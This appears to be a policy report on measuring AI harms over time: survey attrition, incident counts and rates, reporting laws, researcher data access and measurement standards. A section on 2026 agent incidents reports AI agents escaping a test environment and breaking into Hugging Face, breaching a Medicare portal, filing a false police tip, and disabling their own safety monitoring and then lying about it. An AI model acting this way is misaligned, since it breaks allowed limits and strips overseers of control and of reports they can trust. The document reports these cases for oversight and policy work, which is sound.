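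In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 85.9% of the 14-day group completed the final survey but only 74.3% of the one-day group did. Money probably explains part of this, since the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group $5.71. Uneven drop-out can create an effect or hide one. Let $a_T$ and $a_C$ be the shares who dropped out of the 14-day and one-day groups, and let $d$ be the difference in loneliness change between people who left and people who finished, assumed equal in both groups. Then

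$$\text{effect among everyone} = \text{effect among finishers} + (a_T-a_C)\,d$$

If the effect among finishers is roughly −0.10 standard deviations, then with drop-out shares of 0.141 and 0.257, it disappears only if people who left became less lonely than finishers by about 0.85 standard deviations. That difference is very large, so drop-out probably didn't create the whole effect, though it could have changed its size. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results when they reweighted the finishers to stand in for people who had left.

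Drop-out is much more serious over years. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, and reached 439 of them (37%) about a year later. At that yearly rate, about 60 would remain after three years. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) kept a larger share, with 114 of 149 people returning after a year, but these people had already been patient enough to finish a five-week study. Even at that rate, only about ten of the 149 would remain after ten years.

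Of the 439 people who answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and lighter users were more likely to have stopped. A second survey of current users alone would have shown heavier average use even if the people who stayed hadn't changed their habits. Zhang and colleagues included people who had quit and corrected statistically for those who didn't answer. They found that people who stayed more engaged with AI companions had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. But the later measures of engagement, time with others and well-being all come from the same survey, so unhappiness may instead have led people to the chatbots.

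Zhang and colleagues also changed a question between waves of their study. The first survey asked people to choose one main reason for using chatbots, while the second let them rate each reason separately. Those answers couldn't be compared, so the researchers compared the two years using the descriptions that people had written in their own words both times. Among 331 continuing users, the number describing companionship rose from 173 to 217.

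A long-running survey needs new recruits in every wave as well as returning participants. Returning participants show how individuals change, and new recruits show how the whole population of users changes. If returning participants differ from new recruits of the same age and habits, drop-out or repeated questioning has probably caused the difference.

Averages can also change because the mix of users changes. Suppose 10% of adult users and 20% of teenage users depend on a chatbot in an unhealthy way. If teenagers grow from 10% to 40% of users, the overall rate rises from 11% to 14%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. Researchers should publish results by age and also recalculate the overall rate for a fixed mix of ages.

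Zhao and colleagues point out that as more people use AI, researchers will struggle to find non-users for trials that introduce it. They expect trials that withhold AI from users to become more important. These trials have a narrower scope, because a person who gives up AI for two weeks still lives among friends and colleagues who use it.

### What a count of incidents depends on

Sudden harms are easier to count, but the number of reports depends on much more than how dangerous the systems are. The definition decides which events qualify. A duty to report affects whether companies come forward. Somebody has to detect the event and connect it with AI. A denominator, such as the number of conversations or miles driven, is necessary to turn the count into a rate. For a fixed definition,

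$$R = U \times h \times s$$

where $R$ is the number of reports, $U$ is the amount of use, $h$ is the number of incidents per unit of use, and $s$ is the share of incidents that reach the list.

Suppose reports of AI incidents rise from 100 to 200 in a year, while the share of incidents that are reported rises from 10% to 15%. A newspaper could accurately write that reported incidents had doubled, but the true number would have risen by only a third, from 1,000 to about 1,333. If use tripled over the same year, incidents per unit of use would have fallen by about 56%, so each use would have become less risky even though more people were harmed.

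The conclusion depends heavily on the share of incidents reported, which nobody knows well for AI. If the share had dropped to 5%, the true number of incidents would be 4,000 and harm per use would have risen by a third. Harm per use would be unchanged at a share of about 6.7%, so an analyst needs to know whether the share was above or below that figure to tell whether the systems became safer.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

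Researchers can use two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 appear on both. The second list caught 24 of the first list's 120, or 20%. If it catches 20% of all incidents, its 80 entries imply a total of 400:

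$$N = \frac{120 \times 80}{24} = 400$$

The two lists together contain 176 different incidents, so if the total is about 400, about 224 are missing from both. This estimate of the total is imprecise because only 24 incidents appear on both lists, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 280 to 500.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two lists compiled from newspapers are not independent, because an incident that no journalist covers can't appear on either. The estimate of 400 would therefore cover only the kind of incidents that reach the news, and there could be another 4,000 that never do. A list from the press and a list from hospitals or company logs would make a better pair.

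The estimate also depends on recognising when both lists describe the same incident. If the analysts missed six of the 24 shared incidents because the lists described them differently, the estimate would rise to 533. Both lists must also define an incident the same way, but Rao and colleagues cite a finding that each AI incident database uses its own definition.

### Press reports and a legal duty

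The best-known public list of AI harms is the AI Incident Database, which collects news articles and other reports. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, counted more than 2,000 reports in it and noted that it covers tangible harms from released systems but does not track near misses or vulnerabilities. Several reports may describe the same incident, so the number of reports can exceed the number of incidents. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents and hazards in the news. Its count could rise because AI did more harm, because journalists became more interested in AI, or because the OECD changed the software.

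In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, even if the press does not cover them. The order covers driverless systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person stays responsible. A company named in the order must report a qualifying crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

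| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | US crash-reporting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | News and submitted reports | News, sorted by software | Companies |
| Legal duty to report | No | No | Yes |
| What counts | Harm involving AI | Incidents and hazards | Crashes above set thresholds |
| Denominator | None | None | None |

A company that is legally required to report harms may not learn of all of them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that driverless cars usually record crashes in detail, while the maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. A company whose cars automatically send back data may therefore report more crashes than a company whose cars don't, even if the first company's cars are safer.

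The order has also changed several times. As first issued, it gave companies one day to report a crash in which an air bag deployed or a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA (2021) soon decided to allow five days for these crashes. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists a five-day rule for less serious crashes among the changes that took effect in May 2023. Since June 16, 2025, companies have had to report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. The 2025 version also set a minimum level of property damage for reporting minor driverless crashes and removed most duplicate reports of the same crash.

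It also stopped requiring companies to report a Level 2 driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*. If such crashes had made up 30% of reports, the count would have fallen by 30% without any change on the roads. Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to strengthen the programme instead, because it already missed crashes.

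NHTSA publishes the data from before and after June 16, 2025 in separate files, which is appropriate because the reporting threshold changed. Analysts can make the two sets partly comparable by applying the new threshold to the old reports and removing crashes in which towing was the only qualifying feature. They can't extend the old series forward, because companies no longer send reports of those crashes. As when a test changes, collecting reports under both rules for a few months would have let analysts measure the difference.

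### Crashes per mile

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and it warns that it does not adjust its crash counts for either. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes over 100 million miles and another reports ten over two million. The second company crashes five times as often per mile, even though it reports a tenth as many crashes.

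Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, publishes crash rates that account for miles driven. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. The crash count alone could not have shown this, and it would have kept rising as Waymo gave more rides.

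Waymo supplied the mileage and did the calculation itself. Outsiders can check its crashes against the reports it must file with NHTSA, but the order gives them no way to check the miles. The result also depends on what counts as "comparable", since human drivers crash at different rates on different roads and leave many minor crashes unreported. The gap is large enough that modest errors in the comparison wouldn't reverse it.

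When harm rates are tracked over time, the denominator needs as much care as the count of harms. Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, so its later miles come from city streets, where injury crashes are more frequent per mile. Its overall injury-crash rate could therefore rise even if its driving got no worse. Publishing separate rates for freeways and streets would keep readers from mistaking the change in roads for a decline in driving.

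AI developers could publish similar rates for chatbots and agents, but the right denominator is less obvious. An agent that works alone for eight hours has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question. Incidents per million tasks, per hour of agent work and per user could move in different directions, so developers should publish rates using several denominators and keep the definitions of those denominators fixed.

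### Legal definitions and deadlines

Laws on advanced AI now require some incident reports, but they differ in what counts and how quickly a company must act.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |
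| EU, AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware, depending on the harm |

California's definition covers four situations. In the first, someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury. In the second, a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the third, a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

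New York's lawmakers followed California's approach closely but set a shorter deadline. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The EU's definition is wider and includes incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models allows two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. An amendment postponed the duties of makers of other high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

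### The agent incidents of 2026

In one of several 2026 incidents that tested these rules, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that this did not trigger mandatory reporting, because California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. New York's 72-hour deadline would make little difference in such a case, because it applies only to events that meet the definition. The EU's code could have covered the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach.

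In June an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Nobody was physically hurt, so the breach would probably fall outside California's definition too.

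In a smaller case in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, so it did little damage. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and other press coverage describe a two-month delay before anyone detected and reported it, which the police called unacceptable. Shorter legal deadlines do not shorten this kind of delay, because they start when the company discovers the incident. If detection takes 60 days, a company with 72 hours to report can still comply by reporting on day 63.

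Two cases that OpenAI described on October 20 came closest to falling under California's rule on deception. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. This behavior was a critical safety incident only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement first, and two careful companies could judge the same event differently. A count based on such judgements may change when companies' lawyers reinterpret the law.

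Late discovery also distorts trends. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. Plotting these cases by publication date would show a surge in autumn, while plotting them by event date would show a peak in early summer and an apparent improvement since, although some later incidents may not have been discovered yet. Every record should therefore include the dates when the event happened, when someone detected it and when the company reported it.

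Analysts can correct recent figures for delay if they know when each incident happened and when it was listed. If past records show that 40% of incidents reach the list within a month, 12 listed incidents from last month suggest that about 30 will eventually be listed. Epidemiologists make similar corrections for disease cases. The correction fails if reporting suddenly gets faster or slower, so analysts have to keep re-estimating the delay.

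AI regulators could borrow the two tiers of the crash-reporting order, with quick reports of severe harm and monthly reports of lesser events. The monthly reports should include near misses, as Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024, and unauthorised actions that did no lasting damage. This would produce many more reports, and companies might fear embarrassment, so regulators may have to keep some details confidential. But these events, unlike catastrophes, are common enough to reveal a trend. California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents from 2027, but under the present definition it could report no incidents in a year with dozens of breaches like the one at Hugging Face.

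## Securing lasting access to company data

Only the companies that run chatbots and agents know how much these systems are used, and those figures are needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. To measure harm over thirty years, researchers and regulators therefore need an arrangement that gives them access to the companies' records for that whole period.

### What only the companies hold

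Outsiders can test a released chatbot and collect press reports about it, but they can't see how many conversations it had last month, how often its safety monitor raised an alarm, or how an unreleased model did in the developer's own tests. Companies also usually don't disclose near misses, such as when staff stop an agent just before it deletes a customer's files. Deployers, the businesses that build products on another company's model, have further data on what their users did with the model's output.

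Kolt and colleagues sort what developers could report into three groups. Information on development and deployment, including training runs and usage statistics, would go only to governments, because much of it is commercially sensitive. Information on risks and harms, and information on safeguards and their failures, would also go to other developers and to independent experts. The groups overlap. For example, a new technique for aligning a model is a safeguard, but it also reveals how the developer builds its models.

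A study may need only one release of company data, but a series needs the same data every year. If an access arrangement has a 10% chance of ending in any year, it has a 35% chance of lasting ten years and a 4% chance of lasting thirty. If the yearly risk is 2%, those chances rise to 82% and 55%.

### The loss of Twitter and CrowdTangle

Social media researchers have already lost data access they relied on. Twitter used to let academics collect posts for free through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. The company, now called X, withdrew this free access in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) describes a growing gap since then between the demand for independent evidence and researchers'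 ability to supply it.

Reuters reported in November 2023 that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X. The company later blocked attempts by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, to get data for a study of non-consensual sexualised content, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

Researchers could still buy access to X's data, but the level comparable to what X later offered approved researchers cost at least $5,000 a month, or $600,000 over ten years. They could not pay to keep CrowdTangle open, though Meta offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library. Researchers had to apply for it and move their work to a new tool, which risked a break in any data series they had been keeping.

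### Who decides, who pays and what ends it

| Arrangement | Who decides what outsiders see | Who pays | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary release | The company | The company | A new policy, owner or budget |
| Contract | Both parties, when they sign | Whoever the contract names | Expiry, breach or refusal to renew |
| Trusted intermediary | The intermediary, under agreed rules | Usually a government or an industry | Loss of funding or of trust |
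| Legal right of access | A regulator or court | The state for vetting, the company for supply, researchers for applying | Repeal or weak enforcement |

A legal right of access to company data lasts only as long as the law that creates it, and an executive order is easier to undo than an act of parliament or Congress. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the US government on the training and safety tests of their most powerful models. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

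Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested contracts as a fallback. A contract can bar the government from using a company's reports in antitrust cases or passing them to third parties, which may persuade a nervous company to sign. They also proposed a government clearing house for reports of dangerous capabilities, with 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, so an intermediary needs a secure budget as well as companies' trust.

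### The reports that pilots send to NASA

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked as a trusted intermediary for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a Virginia hillside, killing all 92 people on board. AOPA, a pilots' association, recounts that United Airlines had earlier reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash to the Federal Aviation Administration, which said it didn't know what to do with the information. The United pilots had told their company, but NASA (2021) explains that no mechanism existed to warn other airlines.

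The FAA and NASA started the reporting system in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the body that could punish them. NASA cannot fine anyone or take away a licence.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send reports to NASA. The paper form shown in NASA (2008) puts the sender's details on a separate identification strip. NASA stamps the strip and sends it back, so the sender has proof of filing and NASA does not keep their name. Its analysts also remove the names of companies and other people. Published reports disguise places too, for example by using the code "ZZZ" in place of real airports (AOPA, *Safety through confidentiality*).

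People who report an incident to NASA within ten days get limited immunity from FAA penalties. NASA may not give the FAA anything that might identify the people involved, and the FAA may not ask for it. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 8,841 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which puts the total since 1976 at more than two million. This 22-fold increase in monthly reports does not reflect an equal increase in the danger of flying. NASA welcomed the 2023 surge as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*.

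Like lists of AI incidents, these counts don't measure how often incidents happen, because nobody knows what share of them people report. A rise in that share from 20% to 23% would be enough to explain the 15% increase in yearly reports between 2016 and 2023. Reporting also became easier when NASA opened an online form in 2007. Several people may report the same event. People who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, so the reports probably over-represent broken rules.

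The reports are much better at revealing hazards. By 2017, NASA had used them to issue more than 6,350 alerts (NASA, 2017). They also led to the sterile cockpit rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

An AI version could likewise keep the body that collects reports separate from the body that punishes. Kraprayoon and colleagues noted that companies might worry less about reporting to a body within NIST, because NIST is not a regulator. Hiding identities would be harder, because the United States has thousands of airports but only a few frontier developers, and a description of an unusual agent could identify its maker. Removing company names also makes it impossible to track one developer over time. An intermediary could replace each name with a code that stays the same from year to year, and let only vetted analysts see the coded records.

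### Article 40, from application to data

Before the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers' access to platform data depended on the platforms' voluntary initiatives, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator handles most applications for data access because most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland. The Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

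Article 40 creates two rights. Under paragraph 12, researchers can get data that is already public on a platform, and they apply to the company itself. Under paragraph 4, researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can get non-public data, such as what a platform recommended to its users or the results of its internal experiments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out most of the procedure for non-public data:

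1. The researcher consults the catalogue of data that each company must publish, then applies through an EU portal. The application may also ask for data that the catalogue omits.
2. The regulator in the platform's home country has 80 working days to send the company a formal request for the data or explain to the researcher why it won't. It can take longer in justified cases.
3. In the request, the regulator sets the dates on which access starts and ends. It also decides whether the researcher receives a copy of the data or works on it in a secure environment.
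4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.
5. A company that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The parties have 20 working days to start and at most 40 to finish. If they reach no agreement, the regulator's decision stands.
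6. The company opens access and supplies the documents needed to understand the data, including codebooks and logs of changes.

If every stage takes as long as the rules allow, the process lasts nearly eight months, not counting extensions or lawsuits. The regulator can also withdraw access later, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* summarises the seven criteria applicants must meet. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The data must be necessary and proportionate to the research, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children.

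In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied for data to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused on February 19, 2026, because the application failed five of the seven criteria. For example, the team hadn't proved that its members were academics, because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers from an 18-month pilot programme, adds that funders may want proof of data access before they pay, but getting access takes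 money.

National regulators had received 49 applications for vetted data access by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that a Commission official said at about the same time that nobody had yet obtained data. Later accounts conflict. On September 4, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews. Twelve days later, Bruns reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, that regulators had approved no application. Even if Vermeulen and Lemoine are right, the vetted-access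 procedure produced very little data in its first ten months.

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more visibly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling report that for five months after the right took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 X accepted 4.7% of applications and mentioned only three employees working on them, all part-time. The Commission also ruled that X may not charge eligible researchers for public data or forbid them to collect it automatically. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying. The fine came more than two years after the right took effect, and a delay that long would leave a large gap in any monthly series.

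Article 40 also suits single projects better than long series. Every grant of access has an end date, and a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. Suppose grants last two years and 90% of renewals succeed. A ten-year series on one platform would then have a 66% chance of getting through its four renewals, and a ten-year study of five platforms would have a 12% chance of keeping access to all of them. A long-term programme would need a standing grant that continues unless the regulator finds a reason to end it.

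### What exists for AI

AI companies release some usage data voluntarily. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published Economic Index reports on how people use Claude, and OpenAI published a study of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in September 2025. Both companies used software to sort conversations by topic or task, so researchers did not have to read them. These reports provide useful denominators for calculating rates, but the companies choose the categories and dates and can stop publishing at any time.

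Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Kolt and colleagues had proposed that only developers who contribute to such an exchange should receive information from it, which gives others a reason to join. Such an exchange can help companies fix problems sooner, but it doesn't give the public data to follow over time.

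Government institutes have mainly obtained access to models. Leading developers promised the UK government early or priority access in 2023. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. An institute can run its own tests on a model, but it cannot learn from the model how the public has used it.

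A legal right to such records will soon apply to one AI company. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the Act's strictest rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the duties, including Article 40, to apply from January 2027. Access for vetted researchers will matter more here than on social media, because conversations with a chatbot are mostly private and the right to public data doesn't cover them.

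It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the right covers. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its web search, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might be unable to study how ChatGPT responds to lonely teenagers, though they could still study how it cites newspapers.

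### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Developers have good reason to be careful with these records, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and marriages, and removing their names doesn't always hide who they are. Secure rooms, physical or online, reduce the risk. Researchers analyse the records there on a controlled computer and take out only results that someone has checked. The EU rules require the operator to give each researcher a personal login, restrict them to the approved data, log what they do and provide enough computing power.

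Secure rooms make findings harder to verify, because other scientists can't see the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that the most sensitive research will need new forms of peer review. One solution would be to let a second team repeat the analysis in the same room.

With an aggregate query, researchers never see the records at all. They send a question and receive a number, such as how many users mentioned self-harm last month. Even a number can expose someone. If the answer for a small town is 41, but 40 when the query leaves out people over 90, and only one such person lives there, the researcher has learned something about that person. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each count. In the standard method, where each person changes a count by at most one,

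$$\text{standard deviation of the noise} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much one person's data can affect what the company publishes. Including or removing that person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ protects privacy better.

A long series weakens this protection, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up when the same people appear in every release. If the total must stay at 1 over ten years of monthly figures, each of the 120 figures can have an $\varepsilon$ of only 1/120, which adds noise with a standard deviation of about 170. That hardly affects a count of 20,000 but makes a count of 100 useless. Aggregate queries therefore work well for common events, but studying rare and severe harms requires a secure room where researchers can read individual cases. Companies may still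 prefer to offer only totals. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit the lack of a legal definition of "data" to narrow it to aggregated, predefined datasets.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusal. Under the EU rules, commercial considerations can change how researchers get access but do not automatically justify denying it. Bruns notes that platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to customers. AI developers have a stronger reason to refuse when the data would reveal how they train their models, but measuring harm over time mostly does not require such details.

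Security is the strongest objection to sharing company data, since a log of successful jailbreaks or test results on biological weapons could help an attacker. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialised agencies, such as those for biosecurity, might receive the most dangerous material. The public could still see how many such cases occurred each year.

### Terms for an agreement that lasts

A durable agreement starts with every company reporting the same fields for each month and each exact version of a system: the amount of use, the share of use that its monitor checked, the number of alarms, the number that staff confirmed, and the version of the monitor. Without the share checked, readers could misjudge which company has the higher rate of problems. Suppose one company checks a random tenth of its conversations and reports 50 confirmed cases per million total conversations, while another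 checks all of its conversations and reports 200 per million. If their monitors are equally good, the first company's true rate is about 500 per million.

The agreement should also specify who may see individual records, in what kind of room, and how much noise the company may add to published counts. Changing the amount of noise would change the published series, so the parties should fix a privacy budget for the whole period instead of negotiating it every year.

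Companies should give notice, perhaps 90 days, before they change a definition, monitor or interface, and should run the old and new versions side by side for at least a month. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* cites Meta's work with academics on the 2020 US election as an example of how undisclosed changes to an algorithm can bias research. A company that has to fix a dangerous fault at once could make the change first and report it within days.

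Twitter's change of owner shows why a company's duties under a data access agreement must survive a merger or sale. The agreement should bind any successor and require the seller to get the buyer's written acceptance. If the company goes bankrupt, its records may be among the assets for sale, so the agreement should also specify who may keep using them.

Regular deposits protect past data if other arrangements fail. Every quarter, the company would send the common fields and a small, de-identified sample of cases to an independent archive, and researchers could open these deposits if the company stopped reporting. The sample would be small because a full copy of everyone's conversations would be a tempting target for thieves.

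Nobody can deposit or request data that a company has already deleted. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, raises this problem for the game platform Roblox, where much of what researchers would need to study grooming, such as live voice chat, is never stored for long. An Article 40 application takes nearly eight months, so a chatbot company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have none left from the period in question by the end of the process. The agreement must therefore specify which records the company keeps from the first day, and for how long.

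## Setting standards so that different bodies measure the same thing

Two bodies with access to the same model can still report different numbers for it. In autumn 2024, three government institutes gave the same school mathematics test to the same model, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the scores differed by more than five percentage points. Agreed written standards can prevent such differences, but the best-known AI standards cover how companies manage AI rather than how to measure it.

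### Four kinds of standard

| Kind | What it specifies | Example | What two bodies that follow it may still do differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement procedure | Tasks, prompts, settings and scoring | NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on benchmark tests | Choose different benchmarks |
| Management system | How an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes | ISO/IEC 42001 | Measure different properties, or none |
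| Reporting format | What must accompany a result | The US crash report for automated vehicles | Use different methods to get the result |
| Competence | What testers or certifiers must know and be able to do | ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify companies under 42001 | Apply different methods, each of them well |

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 has shown an outside body that it has a process for managing AI. The certificate is not a test result, and the company's chatbot may still comply with dangerous requests. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as intended mainly for organisations' internal use.

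### Who writes standards and how long they last

ISO and the IEC are international organisations of national standards bodies. Companies, universities and public agencies supply the experts who write the drafts, and each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Writing a standard typically takes about three years. Members review each published standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 and ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, so their first reviews are due by the end of 2028 and in 2030, respectively.

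CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts, write the standards for the EU's AI Act through their joint committee, JTC 21. They normally put each draft through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. If the standard passes, every member must adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how a standard then gains legal effect. The Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

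NIST's staff write its guidance, publish a draft and invite comments. The guidance is voluntary and isn't put to a vote. This can be quicker than a process that requires one, but the US government can change or withdraw the guidance on its own.

### How laboratories show that they agree

Laboratories can follow the same written procedure and still get different results, so measurement fields also use reference materials. NIST, for example, sells jars of peanut butter whose composition it has certified. A food laboratory can analyse a jar and see how far its own results are from the certified values. In AI, an openly available model with fixed weights could similarly be used to check a whole testing process, and a file of stored answers with agreed marks could be used to check the grader alone. Testing doesn't use up the weights as it does a physical sample, but any reference model will eventually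 be too weak for the newest tests.

Laboratories also state the uncertainty of each result. In a comparison round, an organiser has every laboratory measure the same object and then calculates

$$E_n = \frac{x_{\text{lab}}-x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{U_{\text{lab}}^2+U_{\text{ref}}^2}}$$

Here $x_{\text{lab}}$ is the laboratory's result, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference value, and each $U$ is a margin that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. An $E_n$ between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. Suppose the reference rate of harmful answers is 4.0% ± 0.6 points and a laboratory reports 5.5% ± 0.8 points. Then $E_n$ is 1.5, so the laboratory has either made an error or understated its uncertainty. A laboratory could pass by claiming a very wide margin, so organisers should publish the margins too.

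When two institutes take part in the same regular comparison rounds for years, analysts learn how far their results usually differ. If one institute can no longer run a long series of measurements, the other can then take over without a break in the series.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The network was set up in November 2024 and connects institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In its pilot exercise, three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with these scores:

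| Institute | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

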